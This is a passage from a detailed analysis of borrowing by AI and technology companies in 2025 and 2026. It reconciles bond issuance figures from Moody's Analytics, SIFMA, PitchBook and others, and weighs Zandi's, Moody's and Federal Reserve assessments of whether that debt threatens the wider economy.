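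The asset manager M&G similarly calculated that, even after selling billions of dollars of bonds, some hyperscalers would owe only 0.4 to 0.7 times their yearly earnings, compared with an average of just under three times for US investment-grade companies. Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist interviewed by Goldman Sachs, concluded that the hyperscalers could add a lot more debt and still borrow easily.

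The financial strength of the four largest US internet companies in 2025 is only partly reassuring. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell to $200 billion from $237 billion a year earlier. If their spending keeps growing faster than their income, they will need to borrow more, and their low debt ratios will rise.

Oracle is already much closer to the telecom pattern. It would need 7.4 years of operating income to repay its debt, while an investment-grade company usually needs 2.5 to 3.5 years. In the three months to August 2026, Oracle's capital expenditure more than tripled from a year earlier to $28.5 billion, and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, according to Thoelcke. Its interest costs rose by 55% to $1.4 billion.

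CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, has $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, so a fall of about 4.4% in the value of its assets would wipe out the shareholders' stake on paper. Its liabilities equal about 96% of its assets, compared with 48% for the hyperscalers in the third quarter of 2025.

Zandi's ten companies include neither CoreWeave nor OpenAI, which has huge spending commitments and no profits. Shay Boloor, a strategist at the research firm Futurum Equities, told Paoli that OpenAI's failure would do substantial damage, mainly to companies that depend on it, such as Oracle. The ten-company total is a poor guide to where defaults might begin, because it leaves out some of the weakest borrowers and most of the companies in it are among the least likely to default.

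Boloor himself was optimistic. He argued that the previous six months had shown that demand for AI was booming, and Paoli's article cites a 66% rise in Nvidia's data center revenue as support. Nvidia's sales reflect how much computing capacity companies are building, but they don't show whether customers will eventually pay enough to use it. Lucent and Nortel also sold a lot of equipment before the telecom companies ran out of money.

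### Chips lose value faster than fiber

George Calhoun, a professor at Stevens Institute of Technology, warns that newer chips could make current ones uncompetitive before their owners have finished paying for them. Computer hardware accounts for most of the cost of an AI data center, and chips improve much faster than fiber or wireless equipment. The telecom companies faced less of this risk, and much of the older internet and wireless infrastructure is still in use.

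The difference matters most if demand arrives late. The telecom industry expected traffic to double every 100 days. If a company had laid enough fiber for three years of growth at that rate, the fiber would have taken about 11 years to fill at the actual rate, but it would still have worked. An AI company that had to wait 11 years for customers would have to replace its chips at least once before most of those customers arrived.

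IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put the useful life of data center equipment at five years, after which "you've got to throw it away and refill it" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025). He also calculated that $8 trillion of data center spending would require about $800 billion of profit a year just to cover interest. This estimate is less convincing because it assumes that companies borrow all the money at 10%. Meta's five-year bonds paid 4.2% in October 2025, and the hyperscalers still pay for much of their spending out of cash flow. But replacing the equipment would be expensive even for a company with no debt.

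The people who originally paid for fiber lost most of their money long before traffic caught up, and later owners got the benefit of its long life. Lenders would probably recover even less from chips, but because chips have short lives, a surplus would shrink within a few years if AI companies stopped replacing old ones. Alphabet could wait that long because it has advertising income. CoreWeave has to repay its debts from the rent on its computers, so a few years of low rents could ruin it.

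The resale value of chips matters more for some loans than for others. Investors in ordinary hyperscaler bonds rely on the whole company's cash flow, while other lenders rely more directly on the chips. Chicago Booth describes a deal for the AI developer Anthropic in which a separate entity borrowed money against chips made by Broadcom. Anthropic's payments are meant to cover the debt, and if they stop, the lenders can have the chips sold.

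Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the chips sell for less than the debt. That protects investors in the safer part of the loan, while those in the riskier part depend on the chips. Like Lucent and Nortel, Broadcom is taking on risk to help a customer buy its products. It would probably have to pay during a slump in AI, when its own chip sales would also be falling.

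## What the $108.7 billion figure counts

Technology companies issued $108.7 billion of bonds in the fourth quarter of 2025, the Washington Post reported on 23 January 2026. This was the largest total for any quarter in data from Moody's Analytics. It was roughly double the third-quarter total, which must therefore have been around $54 billion. Technology companies issued another $15.5 billion in the first two weeks of 2026.

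The January sales came at a slightly slower pace than the record quarter's average of $8.4 billion a week, though the article presents them as a sign that the trend was continuing. Two weeks is also too short to show a trend, since a single sale as large as Meta's in October would have nearly tripled the total.

The doubling from the third quarter partly reflects the timing of bond sales. Oracle's $18 billion sale on 24 September probably made up about a third of the third quarter's total. If Oracle had sold those bonds a week later, technology borrowing would have more than tripled, from about $36 billion in the third quarter to about $127 billion in the fourth.

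### What the Post did not publish

The Post did not list the companies that Moody's Analytics counts as technology companies. It says, citing Moody's data, that automakers, utilities and other heavy industries have historically issued the most bonds. Moody's Analytics therefore seems to sort the whole bond market by industry, with $108.7 billion as its total for technology.

Analysts disagree about which companies belong to the technology industry. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) charts the year's 20 largest "Big Tech AI" bond issuers, which sold about $213 billion in total. They include American Express ($14 billion), the payment companies Global Payments ($6 billion) and Visa ($4 billion), and the Chinese company Alibaba ($6 billion). Counting only American makers of software, chips and computers would exclude all four and lower the total by $30 billion.

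The article doesn't mention currencies either. Semafor put Alphabet's November borrowing at $25 billion, while counts that include only dollar bonds put it at $17.5 billion for the same week. The difference is the €6.5 billion that Alphabet raised in Europe.

Private placements could make a bigger difference, because some counts include them and others cover only public sales. In a private placement, a borrower sells bonds to a limited group of large investors without registering them with the SEC. The largest doubtful case in the quarter is the bonds for Meta's Hyperion data center, which might not be classified as technology bonds even in a count that includes them.

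It is also unclear whether Moody's Analytics included bonds that replaced old ones. "Issued" normally refers to gross issuance, which includes them, but Zandi's December comparison with the 1990s left them out, according to Finbold. The $108.7 billion could come from the same series, in which case gross issuance was higher.

Technology companies were already adding debt before the record quarter. Reuters' *AI spending spree drives global tech debt issuance to record high* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 1,000 technology companies, in which the median company's debt at the end of September was 0.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. That ratio was still low, but nearly double its level during the borrowing surge of 2020. Refinancing alone would not raise it.

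The figure doesn't measure borrowing for AI either. When the Post asked Apple about its bonds, a spokesperson pointed to a filing that lists share buybacks among the possible uses of the money. The figure also leaves out loans, which pay for many data centers. MUFG expected technology companies and businesses close to AI to take out almost $300 billion of leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt or a low credit rating) in 2025.

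### Which year the $296.6 billion belongs to

The Post qualified the record by noting that technology companies' borrowing in 2021 was higher than in 2025 after adjustment for inflation. The same sentence gives a figure of "$296.6 billion in 2025 dollars issued that year", which leaves unclear whether "that year" is 2021 or 2025.

The total is almost certainly for 2021. A 2025 total would already be in 2025 dollars, so there would be no reason to specify that. The rest of the sentence, about interest rates being much lower "at the time", can only refer to 2021. A writer showing that 2021 was the bigger year would also naturally give that year's total.

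A month later, however, Ma (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* that the fourth quarter brought 2025 to "a full-year total of nearly $300 billion". Ma credits Moody's Analytics and repeats the Post's figures of $108.7 billion and $15.5 billion. Ma probably read the Post's sentence the other way, though Moody's Analytics may have supplied a separate total for 2025 that happened to be similar.

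The quarterly figures allow a rough check of the $296.6 billion total for 2025. The third and fourth quarters add up to about $163 billion, so technology companies would have had to sell about $133 billion in the first half, an average of $67 billion a quarter. That is more than they sold in the third quarter, even with Oracle's $18 billion.

Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Costly AI Bet Rides on Hundreds of Billions of Debt* (2025) put technology companies' sales in the US public bond market at about $157 billion by 25 September. Adding the $108.7 billion gives about $266 billion for 2025, which is consistent with $296.6 billion being the higher, 2021 figure. The comparison is not conclusive, because Moody's Analytics may count bonds that Bloomberg leaves out. The Moody's total for 2025 could be anywhere from $163 billion to just under $296.6 billion, so Ma's "nearly $300 billion" might be right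 by accident.

### In what sense the quarter was a record

The fourth quarter of 2025 was a record in dollars not adjusted for inflation. The Post does not say that Moody's Analytics adjusted the quarterly figures, and a quarter in 2021 may have been larger after adjustment. US consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025, so that quarter would have needed sales of roughly $91 billion, about 37% of the 2021 total, to match $108.7 billion in 2025. Sales can be that concentrated, since the fourth quarter of 2025 accounted for at least 37% of its year's total.

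Borrowing was also much cheaper in 2021. Companies with investment-grade ratings paid an average of 1.71% on new bonds in January 2021 and 2.59% that December, according to S&P Global. Amazon and Oracle were among the ten largest issuers, and both were refinancing much of their old debt at the low rates. By the end of 2025, US investment-grade bonds yielded an average of 4.88%, according to the *Quarterly Report* (2025) from SIFMA, the trade association of American securities firms. Technology companies could therefore borrow less in 2025 than in 2021 and still take on higher interest bills.

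Companies as a whole raised $13.7 trillion worldwide from bonds and syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) in 2025, above their inflation-adjusted 2021 peak of $13.5 trillion, according to the OECD (2026). If the Post's comparison is right, technology companies lagged behind this broader recovery over the full year, despite their record final quarter.

### How other counts compare

Several other firms count technology bonds. PitchBook, a financial data company, and Bank of America both track the hyperscalers. PitchBook's figures appear in two Axios articles, *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree to fund AI* and *Big Tech bets big on bonds* (2026). Dealogic, which records securities sales, has one total for the hyperscalers, reported in Duprey's *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More Than In the Last 5 Years* (2026), and much larger totals for the whole industry, reported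 by Reuters.

| Data provider | What the total covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | Technology companies, list unpublished | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $108.7 billion |
| PitchBook | Hyperscalers | Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $60 billion |
| SIFMA | "High technology" companies in the US corporate bond market | Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $74 billion |
| PitchBook | Five hyperscalers, US sales only | 2025 | a little over $90 billion |
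| Dealogic | Five hyperscalers | 2025 | about $108 billion |
| Bank of America | Five hyperscalers, including Hyperion | 2025 | $121 billion |
| S&P Global | Listed North American IT companies, apparently without Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 2025 | $162 billion |
| MUFG | Public investment-grade technology bonds | 2025, to mid-December | just over $200 billion |
| Dealogic | US technology companies | 2025, to early December | $341.8 billion |
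| Dealogic | Technology companies worldwide | 2025, to early December | $428.3 billion |

The Moody's Analytics figure of $108.7 billion covers the whole technology industry over three months. It is easy to confuse with Dealogic's coincidentally similar $108 billion, which covers five companies over a full year.

The totals for the hyperscalers are close to one another. Oracle's bonds for all of 2025 and the fourth-quarter dollar bonds of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon add up to $88.25 billion. A few billion dollars of smaller sales would bring that to PitchBook's total, or to Vanguard's $93 billion.

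Hyperion accounts for Bank of America's higher total. Quartz reports that the bank counted around $75 billion of hyperscaler bonds in September and October. Oracle's $18 billion, Meta's $30 billion and the $27 billion for Hyperion add up to that amount, so the bank was treating the Hyperion debt as Meta's own. Bank of America put the full-year total at $121 billion in a note dated 17 November and gave the same figure in January, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (2026).

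Dealogic seems to leave out Hyperion and include bonds in other currencies. Adding Alphabet's November euro bonds, worth about $7.5 billion, to Vanguard's $93 billion gives roughly $101 billion. Euro bonds Alphabet sold in the spring could account for most of the remaining $7 billion.

The industry-wide totals are harder to reconcile. Dealogic's figure for US companies is about 1.7 times MUFG's, which had been "close to $200 bn" a week earlier. MUFG counts only public bonds with investment-grade ratings. Dealogic's total probably also includes junk bonds, private placements and bonds in other currencies, and the two firms may well define technology differently.

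By Dealogic's figures, the five hyperscalers sold less than a third of the bonds that US technology companies issued in 2025. Headlines about "Big Tech" debt often use industry totals, even though most of that debt comes from companies few readers would consider Big Tech.

Comparisons between years can go wrong in the same way. Another MUFG chart shows borrowing by "big tech AI companies" rising from $17 billion in 2024 to $245 billion in 2025, but it takes its figures up to 2024 from Reuters and its 2025 figure from two other providers. Bloomberg's count, which uses one method for both years, was about 70% higher in roughly the first nine months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. This implies that technology companies had sold around $92 billion by that point in 2024, more than five times the chart's figure for that whole year. Most of the 14-fold increase must therefore come from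 counting more companies.

### Who sold the other $49 billion

Subtracting PitchBook's $60 billion for the hyperscalers from $108.7 billion leaves roughly $49 billion for other technology companies. This estimate is correct only if PitchBook and Moody's Analytics count the hyperscalers' own borrowing the same way, and they may not.

PitchBook's rounded figure closely matches the $62.5 billion of dollar bonds that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold in the quarter. It therefore seems to exclude the Hyperion bonds and Alphabet's euro bonds, which together came to almost $35 billion. Other technology companies sold about $46 billion if Moody's Analytics also excludes those bonds, but only about $11 billion if it includes them.

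SIFMA's data fit the smaller number better. The association put US corporate bond issuance in the fourth quarter at $452.9 billion, with 16.3% of it, or about $74 billion, from "High Technology". Its count includes junk bonds and convertibles as well as investment-grade bonds, so it should cover most technology borrowers in the US market. If the $74 billion includes the $62.5 billion from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, all other technology companies sold about $11 billion of bonds.

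Adding the Hyperion bonds and Alphabet's euro bonds to SIFMA's $74 billion gives $108.6 billion, almost exactly the Moody's Analytics figure. S&P Global's monthly totals allow for at most about $8.6 billion of bonds from ordinary IT companies in November and December, which is also consistent with a small remainder.

The match could still be a coincidence. SIFMA has a separate retail category, which may include Amazon. If so, other technology companies sold about $26 billion, and adding Amazon, Hyperion and the euro bonds to SIFMA's total would exceed the Moody's Analytics figure by $15 billion. SIFMA may also have already counted the Hyperion bonds. They cannot be in its private placements, which made up only 1.1% of the quarter's issuance, or about $5 billion, but they could be among its other investment-grade bonds.

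Still, Moody's Analytics most likely counts both Hyperion and Alphabet's euro bonds. Bonds for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would then make up about 90% of the record, and those for Meta, including Hyperion, more than half. The record would mostly reflect decisions that three companies made within about a month. If other companies' bonds instead came to $46 billion, technology companies of many kinds were borrowing heavily, and the record would better reflect the industry as a whole.

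### Technology's share of all corporate bonds

Technology companies doubled their borrowing while the rest of the market slowed. SIFMA reports that US corporate bond issuance fell 21.2%, from $574.4 billion in the third quarter to $452.9 billion in the fourth. SIFMA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) later revised the fourth-quarter total to $455.1 billion.

A fall in issuance at the end of the year is not in itself a sign of trouble. Issuance had also dropped by 37% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it was 37.7% higher than a year earlier, and technology companies accounted for only part of the increase. Excluding the $74 billion from high technology companies, issuance was still 15% higher than the whole market's in the fourth quarter of 2024.

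Technology companies sold 16.3% of all US corporate bonds in the quarter, according to SIFMA. Dividing $108.7 billion by the market total of $452.9 billion gives 24%, but SIFMA's figure is safer because it uses the same definition for both the technology companies and the total. The 24% figure is higher probably because the $108.7 billion includes the Hyperion debt and Alphabet's euro bonds and the $452.9 billion does not.

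Technology companies' share of corporate bond issuance was almost 9% in the first three quarters of 2025, up from about 6% in the same period of 2024, according to The DESK's *Investor Appetite*. Nine percent of SIFMA's total for those quarters is about $159 billion, close to Bloomberg's $157 billion. Adding SIFMA's $74 billion for the fourth quarter brings technology companies' bond sales in 2025 to around $230 billion, roughly a tenth of the $2.2 trillion that all companies issued in the US market.

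The five hyperscalers had a smaller share. Vanguard puts it at about 6% of US investment-grade bonds in 2025, no higher than in 2022.

Financial companies sold 38.2% of US corporate bonds in the fourth quarter, more than twice the technology share. That is hard to reconcile with Paul Kedrosky's claim in the Washington Post article that technology had become "the largest player of investment-grade corporate debt". The claim works if it excludes finance, since healthcare came next at 11% and energy and power at 9.7%. But energy and power companies moved slightly ahead of technology in the first quarter of 2026, even though technology companies' sales rose to about $101 billion on SIFMA's count.

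Estimates of the share related to AI vary even more. Quartz reported that US companies had sold more than $200 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI infrastructure by the end of October, about 13% of the total. In December, Semafor's *Corporate debt issuance nears record highs on AI investment* (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, put the AI share of the year's $1.7 trillion in corporate bonds at 30%, or about $510 billion. The $1.7 trillion probably covers only American investment-grade bonds, because it is less than SIFMA's total for the United States alone, although Semafor calls it a global total.

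The 30% must rest on a broader definition of AI borrowing than the 13%, and Semafor does mention energy as well as data centers. Two more months of borrowing cannot explain the gap. Quartz's figures imply that companies had sold about $1.54 trillion of investment-grade bonds by the end of October, which leaves about $160 billion to reach Semafor's total. Even if all of that had been for AI, the share would have risen only to about 21%.

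Estimates of AI-related debt depend heavily on whether they include utilities. MUFG calculates that "AI-related" sectors make up 18% of an investment-grade bond index, which measures outstanding bonds rather than new sales. Utilities account for ten of the 18 percentage points, technology and electronics for six, and data centers for two. Much of the utilities' debt has nothing to do with AI. They were among the biggest bond issuers long before the AI boom, although they do need to build power plants and power lines for data centers.

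## January and February 2026: Zandi's warning about the economy and the replies

In January 2026, Mark Zandi warned about the bond sales in a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. He called them "a lot of debt, and a lot of it all of a sudden". He said that when companies pay for risky ventures with debt, "it does put the broader financial system at risk", and therefore the economy.

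The statement contains no probability, amount or date, and Zandi did not say that any technology company would default or that a recession was likely. It is still a little stronger than his LinkedIn post of the previous month, in which debt became a problem only if share prices fell. He had been more tentative still in the autumn, when he wrote in *Is artificial intelligence our economy's friend or foe?* that he was less confident about AI's effect on the economy than about some other subjects, and that the effect had so far been mostly beneficial (Zandi, 2025).

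### From company debt to the wider economy

A lot would have to happen before technology companies' bonds hurt people who don't own any. Zandi's warning compresses a sequence that runs roughly like this:

1. AI brings in less revenue than investors expect.
2. The share prices of AI companies fall.
3. These companies struggle to raise more money.
4. Their bonds lose value, and some of the companies default.
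5. The insurers, funds and banks that lent to them take losses.
6. Lenders become cautious and offer less credit to everyone, or charge more for it.
7. Businesses and households spend less, and people lose their jobs.

The Post article gives some reason for doubt about revenue. Thomas Urano, chief investment officer at Sage Advisory, said that many of the companies receiving AI money build the infrastructure behind chatbots, which does not earn anything right away, and that the revenue model "is still evolving". Neither he nor Zandi predicted that revenue would disappoint.

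Zandi argues that a fall in share prices would make it harder for AI companies to raise money. A company that could raise $10 billion by selling 100 million shares at $100 each would have to sell 250 million at $40, leaving existing shareholders with a much smaller stake. In their February 2026 slides, Zandi and colleagues at Moody's Analytics add that AI companies depend on one another, and warn that this arrangement "could quickly unravel". Chipmakers invest in AI developers, the developers pay for data centers and cloud computing, and the companies that provide those buy chips. If one of these companies runs short of money, the others lose a customer or an investor.

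The slides also predict defaults and strain on the financial system if AI disappoints, but they don't identify the companies that would default or the lenders that would suffer. They assume that those lenders' losses would affect everyone else's credit. That happened in the financial crisis of 2008, when, according to Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, hidden connections between mortgage lenders, insurers and banks spread the losses, and nearly 500 banks had collapsed by 2013. But investors lost most of what they had lent to telecom companies after the dot-com boom, and no banking crisis followed. The outcome depends on who holds the debt and how much they have borrowed themselves.

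### How bondholders can lose money without a default

Bonds can lose value, as those sold in 2021 did, even if the company makes every payment. If an investor pays $1,000 for a 30-year bond with a 5% coupon, and other investors soon demand 6% to lend to the same company, the bond's price falls to about $862. The market usually quotes this as 86, where 100 is face value.

The original investor has lost 14%, or nearly three years' interest. The same rise in yield would cut the price of a five-year bond only to about $957, because the buyer would have to accept the low coupon for just five years. Long bonds are therefore much riskier to hold. In late 2025, Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon all sold bonds maturing in 40 years or more.

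Oracle's bondholders had a loss of this kind, although the company did not miss a payment. City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026) reports that Oracle's spread widened by more than 0.75 percentage points after its $18 billion bond sale in September 2025. For the 30-year bond in the example, a 0.75-point rise in the yield would reduce the price to about $893. One bondholder, the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, has sued Oracle and several investment banks, alleging that the company failed to disclose how much debt it needed. By the time the Post article appeared, Oracle's share price had also fallen by about half from its 10 September peak, so part of the sequence behind Zandi's warning had already happened at Oracle.

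The damage depends on whether the holder has to sell. A life insurer that keeps the bond for 30 years still receives all the interest and the full $1,000, but it misses the chance to earn 6% instead of 5%. A mutual fund recalculates the value of its bonds every day, so its investors see the loss at once. If enough of them withdraw their money, the fund has to sell at the low price, which can push the price down further.

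If only the $108.7 billion of bonds from the record quarter fell 14% in price, the loss would be about $15 billion, spread over many investors, and would not threaten the financial system. The danger would be much greater if investors demanded higher yields from all companies. Even a 5% fall in the value of the $16.9 trillion corporate bond market would cost investors $845 billion.

### The "AI Falls Flat" scenario

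In February 2026, Moody's Analytics gave a 25% chance to a scenario called "AI Falls Flat", in which a bubble in AI shares bursts and the stock market falls by about 25% by the third quarter of 2026. In this scenario, AI companies have difficulty raising capital and managing their heavy debts, and increasing defaults strain the financial system. A short, shallow recession follows, then a recovery with little hiring. AI raises productivity, but by much less than investors had hoped.

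The slides put the odds of another scenario, in which AI causes large job losses, at 20% in the overview of the scenarios but at 15% on the title page of that scenario's section.

| Where the odds appear | AI develops as expected | AI falls flat | Large job losses | Productivity boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics, February, overview | 40% (implied) | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Moody's Analytics, February, section titles | 45% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
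| Lichtenberg, March | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Zandi, April | 45% (implied) | 25% | 20% | 10% |

The overview does not give the odds of the first outcome, but its odds for the other three leave 40%, so each row adds up to 100%. Using the 45% from the section titles with the overview's other odds would give 105%.

The intended figure for large job losses is probably 20%. Lichtenberg gives the same four probabilities as the overview and attributes them to a Moody's report, almost certainly *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that accompanied the slides. The chance that AI falls flat is 25% in every version, so the discrepancy does not affect the scenario that involves debt.

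The job-loss scenario also ends in a recession, but debt does not contribute to it. AI works so well that companies need far fewer workers, and higher productivity justifies high share prices. By early 2026 this scenario seems to have worried Zandi at least as much as the borrowing did. In the notes to *AI*, an episode of the Moody's Analytics podcast, his colleagues joke about trying to talk him "down off the AI-apocalypse ledge". Lichtenberg's article is mostly about Zandi's fear that companies will copy one another's staff cuts.

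### Losses on debt and losses on shares

Moody's Analytics does not calculate how much of the recession in "AI Falls Flat" comes from debt. That matters for Zandi's warning because falling share prices would reduce spending even without debt.

Shareholders would lose far more money than bondholders. The seven biggest technology stocks, the Magnificent Seven, were worth $21.7 trillion in January 2026 and made up 35.7% of the S&P 500, according to Econbrowser's *What Could Go Wrong?* (2026). The whole index was worth about $61 trillion, so a 25% fall would erase about $15 trillion. Even if bondholders lost the entire $108.7 billion, their loss would be less than 1% of that.

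Many Americans own technology shares through their retirement savings. Moody's Analytics calculates that the Magnificent Seven make up an average of 35% to 37% of the most common types of fund in workplace retirement plans. Foreigners and institutions also own some of the shares, so American households would lose less than the full $15 trillion. If households lost $10 trillion and cut their spending by an illustrative two cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $200 billion.

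Share prices would have to fall, not just stop rising, to cause a recession in this way. In its February forecast, Moody's Analytics expected the economy to grow by 2.62% in 2026. It attributed 0.28 percentage points of that to spending by people made richer by AI shares, and 0.22 points to investment in AI. Without these contributions, growth would still be about 2.1%.

Several details suggest that falling share prices cause most of the damage in the scenario. One slide attributes the drop in consumer spending to job losses and falling share wealth, without mentioning credit. *Macroeconomic Outlook*, a set of slides by another Moody's Analytics economist (Chowdhury 2026), describes the same scenario in April with the fall in shares and the recession but no debt or defaults, though this may just be abbreviation. In his own April slides, Zandi plots about 30 threats to the economy by likelihood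 and severity, including a sell-off in AI stocks and a collapse in private credit, but not technology companies' debt. His chart of AI companies' borrowing comes directly after one about overvalued shares, perhaps because he thinks the debt would make a stock market crash worse.

Debt could do this even though the amounts are small, because many lenders have borrowed too. A lender with $20 of assets for every $1 of its own capital loses all of that capital if its assets fall 5% in value. It may have to stop lending well before then, including to companies with no connection to AI. Shareholders usually haven't borrowed to buy their shares, so the same loss makes them poorer but doesn't cause them to default. A dollar lost on debt can therefore do more harm than a dollar lost on shares, but Moody's Analytics doesn't estimate how much more.

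A scenario from S&P Global (2025) shows how uncertain the final steps are. It also assumes that AI shares fall sharply and technology companies with too much debt default. The United States avoids a recession in this scenario, even though the S&P 500 loses more than 50% of its value, twice the fall that Moody's Analytics assumes, and more than 2.5 million American jobs disappear. The two firms thus reach opposite conclusions about whether an AI crash would cause a recession. The difference must come from how their models connect share prices, credit and spending.

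### The Moody's Ratings scenario

In January, Moody's Ratings, the division that grades bonds, published a separate analysis of what would happen if the valuations of AI-related companies fell by 40%. Bloomberg reported it in *AI ‘Contagion Channels’ Show Huge Economic Risk If Bubble Bursts* (2026), two days before the Post published Zandi's warning. The Moody's team, led by Vincent Gusdorf, did not say that AI was a bubble or that such a fall was likely.

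A 40% fall in AI companies' shares may be milder than the 25% fall in the whole market that Moody's Analytics describes. If the Magnificent Seven lost 40% and every other share kept its value, the S&P 500 would fall 14%. For the index to fall 25%, the seven would have to lose 70%, or other shares would have to fall too.

Moody's Ratings suggested several possible triggers, according to Investment Executive, a trade publication for financial advisers. They included evidence that using AI was not making companies more productive, a weak earnings report from a leading AI company, tighter financial conditions and an economic slowdown. The agency also mentioned growing doubts about AI companies' ability to generate cash, since investors were already uneasy about these companies financing one another.

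The agency expects the first losses to fall on AI developers that are not yet profitable, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and on their investors. New funding for these developers would dry up. More than half of the venture capital invested in the first half of 2025 went to AI startups, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor.

The scenario is most detailed on private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. These funds have become some of the biggest lenders to the AI industry. Their loans rarely trade, so investors would have no market price to alert them to a loss and would discover it only when they asked for their money back. If too many asked at once, the funds could limit or suspend withdrawals. By the time a fund reopened, the property or equipment securing its loans might be worth much less. Credit could also tighten because managers would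 have to stop making new loans and renegotiate existing ones to prevent defaults.

Banks seldom lend directly to AI startups, but they lend a great deal to private credit funds. They would also lose fees from share offerings, mergers and managing wealthy clients' investments. Many pension funds now track stock indexes that contain a lot of technology shares and have put more money into private markets, so they could lose on both. The agency also expects pressure on insurers, which could face lawsuits, and on utilities that are expanding to supply data centers.

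Households would feel poorer and spend less, especially on luxury goods, expensive homes and travel. Cities that depend on technology companies would collect less tax as office values fell, and would have to pay more to borrow. These effects would come from falling share and property prices, not from AI companies' debt.

On 23 January, the day the Post article appeared, Moody's Ratings (2026) also listed trouble in private credit among the risks to credit worldwide. It warned that losses could spread through insurers, banks and other funds and make investors demand more compensation for all kinds of risk. Zandi assumed this link between lenders' losses and tighter credit.

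The scenario supports Zandi's general point better than it supports a worry about the record bond sales. Moody's Ratings expects only limited damage to the credit of large, diversified companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, and thinks they might use the crash to buy AI startups cheaply. Long contracts with the technology giants would reduce the damage to data center owners. Bonds for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon probably make up about 90% of the $108.7 billion. The agency worries most about private loans, and the record total excludes most of these.

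### Federal Reserve staff were more worried about share prices

Federal Reserve staff economists assessed the financial system for the policymakers' meeting on 27 and 28 January. Their assessment was not a reply to Zandi, but Ma contrasted it with the record bond sales when the Fed published the minutes in February.

Federal Reserve staff considered the risk from high asset prices "elevated" and the risk from business and household debt "moderate", according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Share prices were near the top of their historical range relative to earnings, partly because investors expected technology companies' profits to grow strongly. The staff expected AI investment to lead to more borrowing, but thought companies could handle the increase because most technology companies had little debt and corporate debt as a whole had grown slowly in recent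 years.

This is an objection to the idea that disappointing AI revenue would lead to defaults. A company with little debt and a profitable older business can write off a failed data center and still pay its bondholders. The argument doesn't apply to share prices, and the staff, like Zandi, considered the market overvalued.

The word "most" also allows for exceptions such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which already had heavy debts. And the staff's reassurance depends on how fast the stronger companies borrow, because a low level of debt is less comforting if it is about to rise quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time invested more than they earned from operations, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog. They had not necessarily run out of cash, because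 earnings are usually calculated after deducting the wear on existing equipment, which uses no cash in the current year.

Elsewhere in the assessment, the staff gave some support to the later part of Zandi's argument, finding that hedge funds and life insurers had borrowed heavily relative to their capital. Life insurers are the largest institutional owners of corporate bonds, so some of the investors most exposed to a fall in bond prices had relatively little capital to absorb it. Banks had plenty of capital by regulatory measures, but less when the staff took market prices into account.

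Some of the policymakers mentioned AI companies' "increased debt financing" as a possible weakness, along with high share prices and the concentration of the market in a few companies.

### Two replies from the bond market

Nathaniel Rosenbaum is a strategist at JPMorgan, which earns fees from arranging technology companies' bond sales. He told City AM that the surge in these bonds was "a net positive" for overall credit quality. Most hyperscalers have higher ratings than the average investment-grade company. A fund that holds only A-rated bonds, for example, would raise its average rating by adding Amazon's, which are rated AA-.

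Like the Federal Reserve staff, Rosenbaum disputes that defaults are likely. But an average can improve while a few borrowers get into trouble. Oracle's bonds, rated BBB in January, lowered the average.

A better average also doesn't help if many borrowers fail for the same reason. Suppose two funds each hold 100 bonds, and every bond has a 1% chance of default in a given year. Both funds would average one default a year. If the companies in the first fund are unrelated, ten defaults in the same year are almost impossible. If the companies in the second all depend on AI, that fund might have no defaults in 99 years out of 100 and 100 defaults in the remaining year.

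The market has moved in this direction, though no real fund is that extreme. JPMorgan says companies connected with AI and data centers make up 14.5% of its index of US investment-grade bonds, and it expects their share to exceed 20% by 2030. Analysts at the investment firm Apollo warned that bonds from many companies and industries increasingly amount to "a single macro trade on AI". These companies include utilities and industrial companies that supply data centers, so an investor can be more exposed to AI than their holdings of technology company bonds suggest.

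John Lloyd, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, told City AM that the technology companies' share prices would fall "if AI blows up", but he expected their credit to remain "very solid". He thinks Alphabet and Meta could borrow much more and still have strong finances.

Lloyd argued that a crash in shares need not lead the giants to default, but he did not claim that their bonds would be a good investment. In March, Kerschner, Lloyd and Koenigsberg (2026), in *How to play the AI mega-theme in fixed income*, wrote that the hyperscalers' spreads would have to change materially before the bonds looked attractive. Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga (2026), in *Après-moi, le déluge*, were still cautious in July because so many new bonds were on the way. Lloyd expects Alphabet to repay its bonds, but anyone who buys them before spreads widen can still lose money, as Oracle's bondholders did.

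His reply does little for weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave, which has no large business outside AI to fall back on.

### Whether lenders would pass on their losses

Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, published *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* at the end of November (Furman, 2026). He accepts that AI may fail to pay off and that investors could lose a lot of money, but he doubts that those losses would spread through the financial system as mortgage losses did in 2008.

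Before that crisis, banks and other firms turned risky mortgages into securities that nearly everyone considered completely safe. Firms used these securities as collateral for loans that they had to renew every night. Some had assets worth 30 to 40 times their capital, so a fall of about 3% in the value of those assets could wipe them out. When lenders stopped trusting the securities, the firms had to find cash immediately.

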